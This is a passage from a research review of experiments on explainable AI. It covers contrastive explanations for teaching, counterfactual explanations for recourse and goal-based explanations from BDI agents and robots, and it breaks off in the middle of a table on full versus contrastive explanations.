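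Help can improve performance during practice but reduce it afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people practised maths problems with or without an AI assistant. People with the assistant did better while they had it, but after it was removed they solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group (p = 0.019, d = −0.20).

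### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that explanations often teach people little because they don't address what those people misunderstand. They propose using contrastive explanations to show why the AI chose its answer rather than the one the person would probably have given. In their experiment, participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who does little exercise, enjoys group and indoor activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

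The system that produced the explanations had four modules:

1. A task model scores each exercise for the person and recommends one, which is the fact.
2. A human model predicts which exercise a layperson would choose, which is the foil.
3. A contrast module works out how the two exercises differ.
4. A presentation module, the language model GPT-4, puts the differences into words and adds common knowledge, such as that cardio exercise helps people lose weight.

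The task model and the human model use the same formula:

score = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is a list of seven numbers that describe how well exercise y suits person x. Two are penalties for exercise that is too hard or too easy, three cover goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility), and two cover preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). A goal that the person doesn't have adds nothing. The weights w determine how much each number counts. The task model's weights come from 322 comparisons between exercises by a kinesiologist (an expert in human movement) on the research team. The human model's weights come from 20 laypeople who made 100 choices without help.

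The contrast module then calculates:

Δg = w_e ∘ g(x, y_fact) − w_e ∘ g(x, y_foil)

Both terms use w_e, the expert's weights, and ∘ multiplies each number by its weight. A positive entry in Δg favours the recommendation, a negative entry favours the foil, and an entry is zero where the two exercises tie. The entries add up to the gap between the two scores, as in the bottom row of the table about the flats.

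The AI recommended pilates for Natalie, and the foil was resistance training. The contrastive explanation said only that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The unilateral explanation listed all the points in favour of pilates: its intensity suits her fitness, it builds strength and flexibility, and people can do it indoors in a group.

### Results on the unaided test

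The 628 participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people with one kind of help, then for five more without help. The AI was right for 10 of the 14 people. One contrastive group saw the AI's recommendation contrasted with the predicted human choice, and another saw it contrasted with a random exercise. A third group chose first and then saw the recommendation contrasted with their own choice.

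| Help with the 14 cases | People | Correct on final test | Effect size against no AI (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast with predicted human choice | 125 | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |
| Contrast with own first choice | 132 | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
| Contrast with random exercise | 146 | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
| Unilateral explanation | 138 | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) |
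| No AI | 87 | 32% | – |

(The scores take account of how people did on the first test. The group sizes follow from the degrees of freedom in the published results.)

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations (p = 0.02, d = 0.35, interval 0.11 to 0.60). The gap was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. After a correction for multiple comparisons, people who saw unilateral explanations did not differ significantly from people who had no AI. But the uncorrected interval in the table lies just above zero, so unilateral explanations may have taught people something too.

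Decisions during the assisted block were no more accurate with the predicted foil (56 per cent) than with unilateral explanations (58 per cent). Buçinca and colleagues say the learning gain came without any sacrifice in accuracy, but the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.39 to 0.10, so a modest loss is still possible.

Overreliance was 58 per cent in both groups. That figure includes people who would have picked the wrong exercise anyway, because the researchers chose the AI's mistakes from the wrong answers that the human model ranked highest. The wrong advice still lowered accuracy. People who received it were right 14 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for people who faced the same cases alone.

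In those cases the foil was wrong too, so the contrast could only direct people from one poor choice to another. Simply mentioning a foil also seems to have influenced people, since participants who rejected the AI's recommendation were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had named it. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones.

### How people felt about the explanations

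After the tasks, participants rated how competent and how free to choose they had felt, and how much they trusted and identified with the AI. People shown a predicted or random foil felt freer than people shown unilateral explanations, perhaps because they saw two options instead of one. They did not feel significantly more competent or closer to the AI.

The group that chose first gave lower ratings on all three measures than the group with predicted foils. People may feel criticised when an AI explains why it disagrees with a choice they have just made. Choosing first also didn't reduce overreliance, which was 59 per cent in this group.

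The ratings barely predicted learning. Feeling competent did not correlate with improvement on the final test, and enjoyment had a very slight negative correlation with it (r = −0.09). People who felt closer to the AI tended to follow its wrong advice more often (r = 0.22). Satisfaction was also a poor predictor of learning in the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues.

### How much the contrast contributed

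No group saw a feature attribution. GPT-4 wrote the unilateral explanations as sentences, so the experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation teaches people more than a bar chart of the seven weighted numbers would.

The two kinds of explanation also contained different information. For the contrastive explanations, GPT-4 received the exact considerations that favoured each exercise under the expert's weights. For the unilateral ones, it received only the recommended exercise, the description of the person and a general list of what experts consider. People who saw contrastive explanations may have learned more because these better reflected the expert's priorities.

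The group with random foils helps to separate these possibilities, since its explanations used the same calculated differences. It scored only two percentage points above the unilateral group, and the group with predicted foils scored another six points higher. These figures suggest that most of the gain came from choosing a good foil, the paper's central idea. But the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09, d = 0.26). With groups of 125 and 146, the experiment would miss a true difference of that size more than 40 per cent of the time. Buçinca and colleagues also point out that a random exercise from a list of seven is often a reasonable choice, so random foils may do worse in medicine, where many treatments would be unsuitable.

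A simpler method would use the expert model's second choice as the foil. In a separate check, the predicted foil matched that choice about 63 per cent of the time. No group saw the second choice as the foil, so it remains possible that the simpler method would teach people equally well without a model of how they think.

Participants who saw their own choice as the foil scored 43 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of those who saw the predicted foil or unilateral explanations. A person's own choice should be the ideal foil if the benefit comes from correcting what that person misunderstands. It may not have helped more because these participants saw fewer contrasts, as they got a unilateral explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues expect models of individual users to improve on a single model of the average person. The 20 laypeople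 disagreed a good deal about some cases. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) investigates how people and language models infer the foil behind a question.

The exclusions may bias the comparison with no AI. The researchers removed 172 of 800 recruits. They applied limits on response time to everyone, but in the AI-assisted groups they also removed people who scored below 20 per cent or chose the same exercise more than half of the time. This could have made the assisted groups look better by removing their weakest members. The paper doesn't report exclusions by group, whereas *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports similar rates for its two groups, 11.7 and 12.9 per cent. The comparison between predicted foils and unilateral explanations is more reliable, because the same rules applied to both.

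People who tend strongly towards actively open-minded thinking are willing to weigh evidence that contradicts their own beliefs. They learned more than others did from contrastive explanations with predicted foils (52 against 42 per cent). With unilateral explanations, the difference was smaller (40 against 38 per cent). Contrastive explanations may therefore be of little help to people who rarely consider other points of view.

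The experiment used one task with the same seven exercises throughout, and participants took the final test immediately afterwards. It also treated one expert's ranking as the correct answer, although another person who identified as a kinesiology expert scored 96 per cent in an early version of the task.

### Withholding the recommendation

An earlier set of experiments had suggested that people don't learn from an explanation if the answer comes with it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up in one question before any help, one with help and one afterwards.

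The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

(final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who improved from 50 to 75 per cent would score 0.5, because they had eliminated half of their errors. For a decline, the researchers divided the drop by the first score instead. Each participant had AI help with some facts. For others, they answered alone and were then told either only whether they were right or also why.

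| AI help | People | Learning with AI help | Told only right or wrong | Told the reason afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without recommendation | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than hearing "correct" or "not quite". The result held when the researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants. The researchers think people learned the fact because they had to use it to work out for themselves which meal the explanation favoured. Evaluative decision support withholds the recommendation for a similar reason.

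The nutrition explanations were already meant to be contrastive, since they included only what was relevant to choosing between the meals. So people learned nothing measurable about food from contrastive explanations shown next to recommendations, but they did learn about exercise. Differences between the tasks could explain this. With two meals, the foil is obvious, and a sentence about avocados doesn't mention the other meal. The nutrition explanations also covered each fact once, while the exercise explanations repeated the same few considerations in 14 cases.

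No single experiment by Gajos and Mamykina compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, though the repeat used volunteers. Green arrows in the display pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise, which may have drawn more attention to the explanation when it was alone. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments didn't test whether people would learn false facts from a faulty one.

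People who enjoy mental effort gained more from explanations without a recommendation (0.388 against 0.255). The exercise experiment found no such difference for its contrastive explanations. It had no group that saw an explanation without a recommendation, though *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had included such explanations in a similar task. Adding that group would have shown whether a better foil teaches people as much as making them find the answer themselves.

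People can apparently learn to recognise a pattern from an AI's accurate answers alone, much as they would from labelled examples. In one study in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, novices practised on scans for which the AI gave only the location of a nodule and the probability that it was malignant. They later did better on unaided cases than people who had practised without AI. The benefit was larger in another of the paper's studies, where the AI also described diagnostic features, so explanations may have added to the learning.

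### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Image-teaching experiments give learners the true answers and use explanations to show them where to look. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) includes the comparison that the exercise and nutrition studies lack. Its method starts with pictures of two birds that a neural network has classified as different species. The network represents each picture as a 7-by-7 grid of cells. The method tries replacing each cell of the first picture with each cell of the second, 2,401 swaps in all, and keeps the swap that most increases the probability of the second species. It can repeat this until the network changes its answer. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the method highlights the beak in both pictures.

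The researchers taught pairs of species to 26 graduate students in machine learning, with nine training pictures and five test pictures per session. After a wrong answer in training, students saw a counterfactual, a Grad-CAM heat map or only a message that they were wrong. They saw no explanations during the test. Students chose between only two species, so a wrong answer was always the foil.

Students got 78.8 per cent of the test pictures right after seeing counterfactuals, 74.3 per cent after heat maps and 71.1 per cent after neither. Goyal and colleagues report that counterfactuals beat no explanation at 87 per cent confidence, but beat heat maps at only 51 per cent. Neither result reaches the usual 95 per cent, and the second is little evidence of any difference. The gap was larger among nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, who scored 72.4 per cent after counterfactuals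 and 61.7 per cent after no explanation, but the researchers didn't test heat maps on them.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, built a contrastive explanation by multiplying three attribution maps, which showed what matters for one species, what does not matter for the other, and where the network is confident. The result highlights the regions that distinguish the two species. Learners studied ten pairs of pictures of two similar warblers with these regions highlighted. They had answered "don't know" to every question beforehand, and afterwards they were right 95 per cent of the time. Other learners scored 77 per cent when they saw the whole pictures and 60 per cent when the highlighted regions were random.

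The contrast with whole pictures suggests that directing learners' attention to the right feature helps them. But the experiment used only one pair of species and had no group that saw ordinary attribution maps, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports a larger experiment with less impressive results, in which 25 online workers learned 155 pairs of birds from explanations that blurred everything outside the highlighted regions. They scored 77.4 per cent with the SCOUT method, 76.7 per cent with the cell-swapping method and 80.5 per cent with a new method that tends to match the same body parts, such as a beak with a beak. On pictures selected because the new method matched parts better than the others, the scores were 62.8, 64.3 and 82.1 per cent. People seem to learn more when an explanation compares the same body part in both birds,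 although choosing the pictures this way exaggerates the advantage. This experiment also lacked both an attribution group and a no-explanation group.

Newer image generators can alter a picture directly instead of borrowing part of another. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier and colleagues (2025) applied this to images of retinal disease, black holes and butterflies. They report that the altered pictures, or counterfactuals, taught people to tell similar classes apart significantly better than traditional approaches did.

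### Later work and lasting effects

No direct replication of the exercise experiment seems to have appeared yet. Most of the related studies from 2026 change how people use an AI, not what its explanations contain. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to help people decide when to hand work to a language model. People who received the feedback performed close to the no-AI control group on an unaided test. The feedback may therefore have helped them avoid losing skill, but this result is not evidence that they gained any.

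In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the help ended. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the help caused the decline. In the researchers' model of ability, skill is linked more closely to how much reasoning people did themselves than to how often they asked for help. The researchers list the quality of explanations as a topic for future work.

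Most of these experiments test people soon after practice, when they may still remember individual explanations. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues for measuring how well people judge new claims on unpractised topics months later. It cites a study by Rani and others in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so the fall could have had another cause.

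## Experiments on acting to change an AI decision

A refused applicant cares less about learning how a system works than about getting a different answer next time. A counterfactual explanation such as "Had your income been $10,000 higher, the lender would have approved the loan" gives the applicant a reason for the refusal and, unlike a feature attribution, a target. Counterfactuals should therefore be most likely to outperform other explanations when people are trying to change a decision.

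Most research on recourse assumes that counterfactual explanations help people change an AI decision. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, report that there are over 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, many of them made for recourse. They also cite a survey of more than 100 such methods, which found that researchers had tested only 21 per cent of them on users.

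### When the suggested change is impossible

A program can only take account of the facts it has. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a borrower who would need to earn $10,000 more but can't take on extra shifts because of childcare. Some invented numbers show what different explanations leave open to her. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 20 on this formula:

score = income in thousands of dollars − ½ × percentage of credit limit used

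She earns $40,000 and uses 60 per cent of her credit limit, so she scores 40 − 30 = 10. The counterfactual is correct, because an income of $50,000 would raise her score to 20, but she can't act on it. A list of reasons ("low income, high credit use") shows her another option, paying for more of her shopping by debit card. Cutting her credit use to 40 per cent would raise her score to 40 − 20 = 20, but the list doesn't include the 40 per cent target. If she stopped at 50 per cent, she would score 15, and the lender would refuse her again.

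Two counterfactuals, one for income and one for credit use, would give her both targets. They could still leave out the plan that suits her best, such as earning $5,000 more and cutting her credit use to 50 per cent (45 − 25 = 20). Publishing the formula would solve the problem, but institutions resist this because they worry that applicants will game the system. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore compared only explanations that reveal part of the rule.

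### Re-applying for an internship

Their participants played career counsellors helping students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. Participants saw the student's stars and an explanation of the refusal, then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star to a skill. The student needed to succeed on re-applying and be ready as soon as possible, because students who waited too long might lose their housing and have to drop out.

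A logistic regression model, which adds up the stars with a different weight for each skill, decided who got the internship. Neither the model nor the program that generated the explanations had any information about the timetable or the student's urgency. In half of the tasks, following the explanation led to success in two semesters, the fastest possible time. In the other half, the timetable meant that the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, and only one of the seven successful combinations fitted into two.

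The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most to the decision. Credit scoring already uses lists of this kind. The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, shown as bars, and the third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. Every participant saw both kinds of explanation in their experiment. The researchers analysed results from 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third.

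| Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters, no conflict | Semesters, conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Experiment 1:** one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| **Experiment 2:** feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| **Experiment 3:** two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

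(The averages for semesters include only successful plans.)

A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the success rate (p = 0.57), although a small advantage remains possible. It made plans slightly shorter when the timetable fitted (p = 0.0002) and much longer when it didn't (p < 0.0001). Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three, compared with only about half with reason codes.

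Most participants copied the counterfactual's courses closely, even when this meant a long wait. With reason codes, participants mentioned time more often in their comments, and many moved on to the second most important skill when courses in the first came too late. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the copying as overreliance on the counterfactual. But following the counterfactual exactly always got the student accepted, whereas an AI's recommendation can be wrong. Some real applicants would sensibly choose a slow plan that is certain to work over a quick one that may fail. The experiment discouraged that choice by paying five cents for a successful two-semester plan, one cent for a three-semester plan and nothing for a failure. At those rates, a two-semester plan with more than a one-in-five chance of success paid more on average than a certain three-semester plan.

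The researchers also designed the conflict, so the experiment can't measure how often counterfactuals would mislead real applicants. They present the result as proof that this can happen, and argue that no algorithm is likely to have every fact that matters to a person. The timetable put reason codes at a disadvantage too, because in these tasks the college did not offer the most important skill in the first semester.

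### More information about the decision

The bars in the second experiment showed how much more one skill mattered than another, but success rates were about the same (p = 0.19), and plans were slightly slower when the timetable conflicted with the explanation (p = 0.01). A long bar seems to have encouraged people to take courses in the top skill even if they had to wait for them. One participant took two courses in astronomy because it looked almost twice as important as the other skills.

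These bars suited planning unusually well because their lengths were the model's weights, which determine how much each extra star adds to the score. SHAP values would have shown how each skill contributed to this student's refusal compared with a baseline, which is less useful for choosing what to improve.

None of the three experiments compared counterfactuals directly with attribution, but the first two can be compared indirectly because they used the same timetables and reason codes. When the timetable caused a conflict, plans made with a counterfactual took an average of 0.43 semesters longer than plans made with reason codes, while plans made with attribution bars took 0.10 semesters longer. This suggests that attribution would also have led to faster plans than a single counterfactual, but the inference depends on the two groups of participants being similar.

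In the third experiment, showing participants two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points over reason codes (p < 0.0001). It also led to faster plans in an additional set of tasks where only one of the two suggestions fitted into two semesters (2.13 against 2.34 semesters). But when neither suggestion fitted, nearly everyone who succeeded took three semesters. A few participants tried to combine the two suggestions, as the borrower could by earning a little more and using a little less credit, but most followed one of them.

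In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative over reason codes. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals and the visual display of the bars. However, the researchers asked for this preference while showing a refused application with no timetable, and it was the timetable that had made counterfactuals a poor guide.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiments can't show how much any explanation helped. That matters because, in the loan study by Forrest and colleagues, people without explanations reversed as many refusals as anyone else. Guessing should have been harder in these experiments, since people couldn't use their knowledge of lending and only seven combinations of courses worked.

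### Exact values and ranges

A counterfactual usually gives one exact value for each feature, but applicants rarely hit a target exactly. Someone told that an income of $854 would bring approval might end up with $900 and not know whether that is acceptable. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared exact values with ranges, such as an income of $412 to $1,013. The range explanations gave a range for every feature, and the program that produced them guarantees approval for any application whose values all fall within the ranges. Röber and colleagues later compared exact values with ranges for house prices.

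The 252 participants imagined that a lender had refused them a loan. Each saw one kind of counterfactual, presented as a table of numbers, a written description or a set of number lines. With the explanation in view, they answered 12 questions of three types: which change was most likely to get the loan approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application could change the least before the approval was lost.

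| | Exact values | Ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Results were significantly better with ranges than with exact values on all three measures, and the difference in correct answers was very large. The first type of question had three options and the second effectively had two, approval or rejection, so people given exact values may have done only a little better than chance.

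However, the questions were easier to answer with a range. A range shows the limits within which an application is safe, so people could find many of the answers by checking whether each number fell inside it. People given an exact value couldn't see those limits, and often assumed that an application was likely to succeed if its numbers were close to the suggested ones, but even a very close application can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The experiment therefore shows that people can easily use the extra information in a range, which is still an advantage for recourse, but not that they had a better grasp of the same information.

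Format had no significant effect on understanding. People finished the questions in an average of 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 minutes with written descriptions, so a visual format may save effort. VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately gave the designs the same content and colours, which may have hidden larger effects of format.

Many participants understood the suggested changes but not the reasons for them. In written comments, 69 people were confused about why the program suggested particular values. Some objected to advice to borrow more or earn less, and one called the system "sketchy". Such advice can accurately describe what the model would approve, and it may have a good reason behind it, such as a bank rejecting loans too small to be profitable. But a counterfactual shows only what change would work, so an applicant can't tell whether the rule behind it is sensible.

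VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether people could interpret counterfactuals. Participants didn't revise and resubmit applications, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterfactuals help people overturn a refusal. It also doesn't show whether ranges are better than attribution or no explanation, because every group saw a counterfactual.

### Feeding an alien colony

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer used a game in which players have to act on what they learn. Players keep a colony of aliens and feed it up to six leaves from each of five plants. A machine learning model uses their choice to calculate how much the colony grows or shrinks. The game lasts 12 rounds, with feedback after every second round. As in recourse, players need to find an input that gets a better output, although there is no refusal to overturn. They can't rely on common sense because nobody knows in advance what these aliens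 eat.

The rule behind the growth depends on combinations of plants. In the version that Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested, more of plant 2 helped only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. They compared two ways to choose a counterfactual. The closest counterfactual is the input x′ that minimises:

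ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

Here h(x′) is the model's output for the new input and y′ is the desired output, so the first term penalises a result that misses the target. The second term penalises distance from the player's actual choice, x, and C sets how much that distance counts. For a plausible counterfactual, x′ must also appear in the model's training data, which is meant to rule out unrealistic suggestions.

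The 40 players given the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger colonies than the 34 given plausible ones, although the researchers had expected plausible ones to help more. The difference emerged late and was significant in the last two rounds, but the result for round 11 (p = 0.012) doesn't seem to include a correction for testing 12 rounds. In the final round, the difference was large (d = 1.10). The two groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, and they rated the feedback as equally helpful.

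A closest counterfactual may be easier to learn from because it changes less. If a player's choice and the suggested one differ only in plant 2, the player can see that plant 2 made the difference, whereas any of the plants could be responsible if four change at once.

This is not strong evidence against plausible counterfactuals in real decisions. Every combination of leaves was possible in the game, and Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a sample of them so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A plausible suggestion was therefore no more realistic than any other, whereas it might be more realistic for a borrower.

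### Better and worse alternatives

*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) describes a later experiment with 161 recruits that varied the direction of the comparison. One group saw upward counterfactuals, which are choices that would have led to a better result. Another saw downward counterfactuals, which would have led to a worse one, and a third saw one of each. The control group saw only a summary of their own past choices.

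Upward counterfactuals led to the best performance. The mixed group came second, ahead of the downward and control groups. People given upward counterfactuals were also significantly better than those given downward ones at identifying which plants mattered. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that upward feedback motivates players more because it fits their goal of doing better.

A simpler possibility is that players copied the better choices they were shown. If someone chose three leaves of plant 2 and read that five would have been better, they could enter five in the next round without understanding why. Someone who read that one leaf would have been worse had to work out that more might help, and still didn't know how many to try. The mixed group had fewer good combinations to copy, which could explain why it came second. Unlike the learning experiments, the game never tested players after the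 feedback had stopped, so a large colony doesn't prove that they could choose well without it.

The result appears to conflict with Celar and Byrne's finding that people made better decisions after reading about a bad outcome. But their participants were deciding whether something was safe, while players of the game were looking for an improvement, as a refused applicant would be.

In AIhub's interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl said that the four groups' subjective ratings did not differ, even though the control group had seen no explanations. As in the internship experiments, people's opinions did not reliably indicate which explanation had helped them.

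Comparison with the control group shows that upward counterfactuals are better than no feedback. Kuhl and colleagues also report that closest counterfactuals outperformed no explanation in a separate study using the same game. But neither comparison shows that counterfactuals are better than attribution, because no group in the two experiments on plausibility and direction saw scores for the plants. Each upward counterfactual also showed players an untried combination that would have done better. The control group got no such information, so any feedback that supplied some might have helped. A bar chart showing that plants 2 and 4 mattered most would have narrowed the search differently, though players would still have had to discover that plant 4 works only in small amounts.

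## Experiments on robots and agents that explain their goals

In most of the experiments so far, an AI gave a verdict and a person decided what to do about it. Robots and software agents act on their own, often many times in a row, and people watching them may want to know what they are trying to achieve, which is what a goal-based explanation provides. Researchers have mostly asked people which of these explanations they prefer or how much they trust the agent, and have rarely tested whether people understand the agent better.

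### From a goal tree to an explanation

Many of these experiments use belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which have beliefs about their situation, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted). Programmers arrange the plans in a tree, with the main goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require every step beneath them, while others require only one of several options. The agent uses this tree to choose its actions, so a program can take the reasons for an action directly from the tree, whereas LIME estimates them.

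Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, also free, which the agent can get if Ann is there. The shop's coffee is good but expensive. On this occasion Ann is out, the agent has money, and it could use either card. It fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

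To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the program collects three kinds of reason:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The program skips any goal that only marks a choice, such as getting coffee from anywhere, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative.
- **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, along with the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
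- **Valuings** are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

| Reason | Kind | Kept in "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
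| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The full answer has six reasons and the contrastive answer has two. Fetching either card would have served the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so that goal and the reasons for adopting it can't explain the choice between the cards. The program therefore keeps only the reasons at or below the point where the two actions branch in the tree.

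How much this shortens the answer depends on the foil. Suppose someone asked why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop. These actions separate at the top of the tree, so by the paper's definitions all six reasons would remain, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing the kitchen over the shop. If the questioner doesn't name a foil, the program keeps every reason that is relevant to any possible foil, which in this example again means all six. (Buçinca and colleagues' exercise system instead predicted the foil from laypeople's choices.)

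Winikoff also compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees, giving the program a foil each time. When the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, however long the full answer was.

### Goals compared with beliefs

Even a contrastive answer can mix goals, beliefs and preferences. Earlier experiments tried to find out which of these elements people want to hear. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), Harbers, Broekens and colleagues brought together three studies of training-simulation characters, whose behaviour trainees need to understand.

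In one study, eight instructors from the Dutch navy played through a fire aboard a ship and then chose the most useful explanation for each of 12 actions. In another, 20 people with no firefighting experience did the same for 16 actions of a leading firefighter at a house fire. The options were mostly goals from different levels of the tree and the belief that triggered the action. In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions. Ten rated the goal directly above each action, ten rated the triggering belief, and ten rated the next goal or action.

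| Kind of action | Instructors choosing a belief | Novices choosing a belief | Cooks' rating of goal and belief (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of several steps, in any order | 17% | 50% | 3.2 and 2.5 |
| One of several steps, in a fixed order | 28% | 34% | 2.9 and 2.8 |
| One of several alternatives | – | 85% | 3.0 and 2.4 |
| Done only under some condition | – | 97% | – |

Instructors usually preferred explanations that cited a goal. Novices also tended to prefer a goal when the action was a step in a fixed order, but they overwhelmingly preferred a belief when the agent had chosen between alternatives or acted only because some condition held. A goal can be nearly useless for explaining a choice. Harbers and colleagues give the example of "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop", which does not explain why the person didn't drive. In such cases, they recommend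 citing a higher goal, like buying ingredients.

They suggest that novices wanted beliefs because people who don't know a task can guess an agent's goal more easily than the circumstances it is responding to. Part of the difference between the groups arises because the instructors did not judge any alternatives or conditional actions. On the two kinds of action that both groups judged, instructors chose a belief about 25 per cent of the time and novices about 43 per cent. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only eight instructors, or to the difference between the two fires.

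The pancake study doesn't fit the idea that choices are best explained by beliefs, because its participants rated goals higher than beliefs for choices too. But they didn't find any of the explanations especially useful. Harbers and colleagues describe the best scores as above average because they take 2.5 as the average, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3.

Broekens, Harbers and colleagues report in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, from the same pancake experiment, that the goal directly above the action did slightly better overall. The best explanation depended on the action, but not in the way they had predicted. When participants saw the whole tree and marked what they would mention themselves, they picked 1.7 items on average, often a goal together with a belief. Of the 88 explanations the navy instructors wrote, 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two. This agrees with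 Miller's claim that people cite one or two causes, and it led Harbers and colleagues to recommend giving a goal and a belief together. However, the explanations that participants chose or rated each contained a single item, so the studies didn't test that combination.

The results also depend on how the programmer built the tree. Two trees can produce identical behaviour but place an action under different goals, so their explanations differ. A goal may therefore be rated poorly only because the programmer chose an uninformative one.

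### Children and parents

*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) examined whether children and adults want different explanations. At a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, a small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy, Jimmy. For each action it offered two explanations, a goal and a belief, and participants marked the one that best helped them understand. One action was telling Jimmy to take dextrose during a hypo (an episode of low blood sugar). The belief was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope with hypos.

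The 19 children, aged 8 to 11, typically chose the goal for six of the nine actions, and the 19 parents for seven. Both groups chose goals significantly more than half of the time, and the parents did so significantly more often than the children (p = 0.042). The difference is only one action in nine, and age may not fully explain it, because the parents were also responsible for managing a child's illness.

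People may have preferred goals here partly because they could infer the beliefs from them. Someone who hears that the robot wants to teach Jimmy about hypos can infer that Jimmy doesn't know enough about them, whereas the belief alone doesn't reveal what the robot will do about it. People couldn't make the same kind of inference about the firefighters' conditional actions, because the goal of putting out a fire doesn't reveal what the firefighter has just seen. Kaptein and colleagues did not break down the preference by kind of action, so their results can't confirm this.

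### Full and contrastive answers

Winikoff tested contrastive explanations using two imaginary machines, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping in a search and rescue. Each participant read three scenarios about each machine. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. The published averages imply that each group had 34 or 35 people.

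At the end, everyone saw both explanations for all six scenarios and chose between them.

| Action | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
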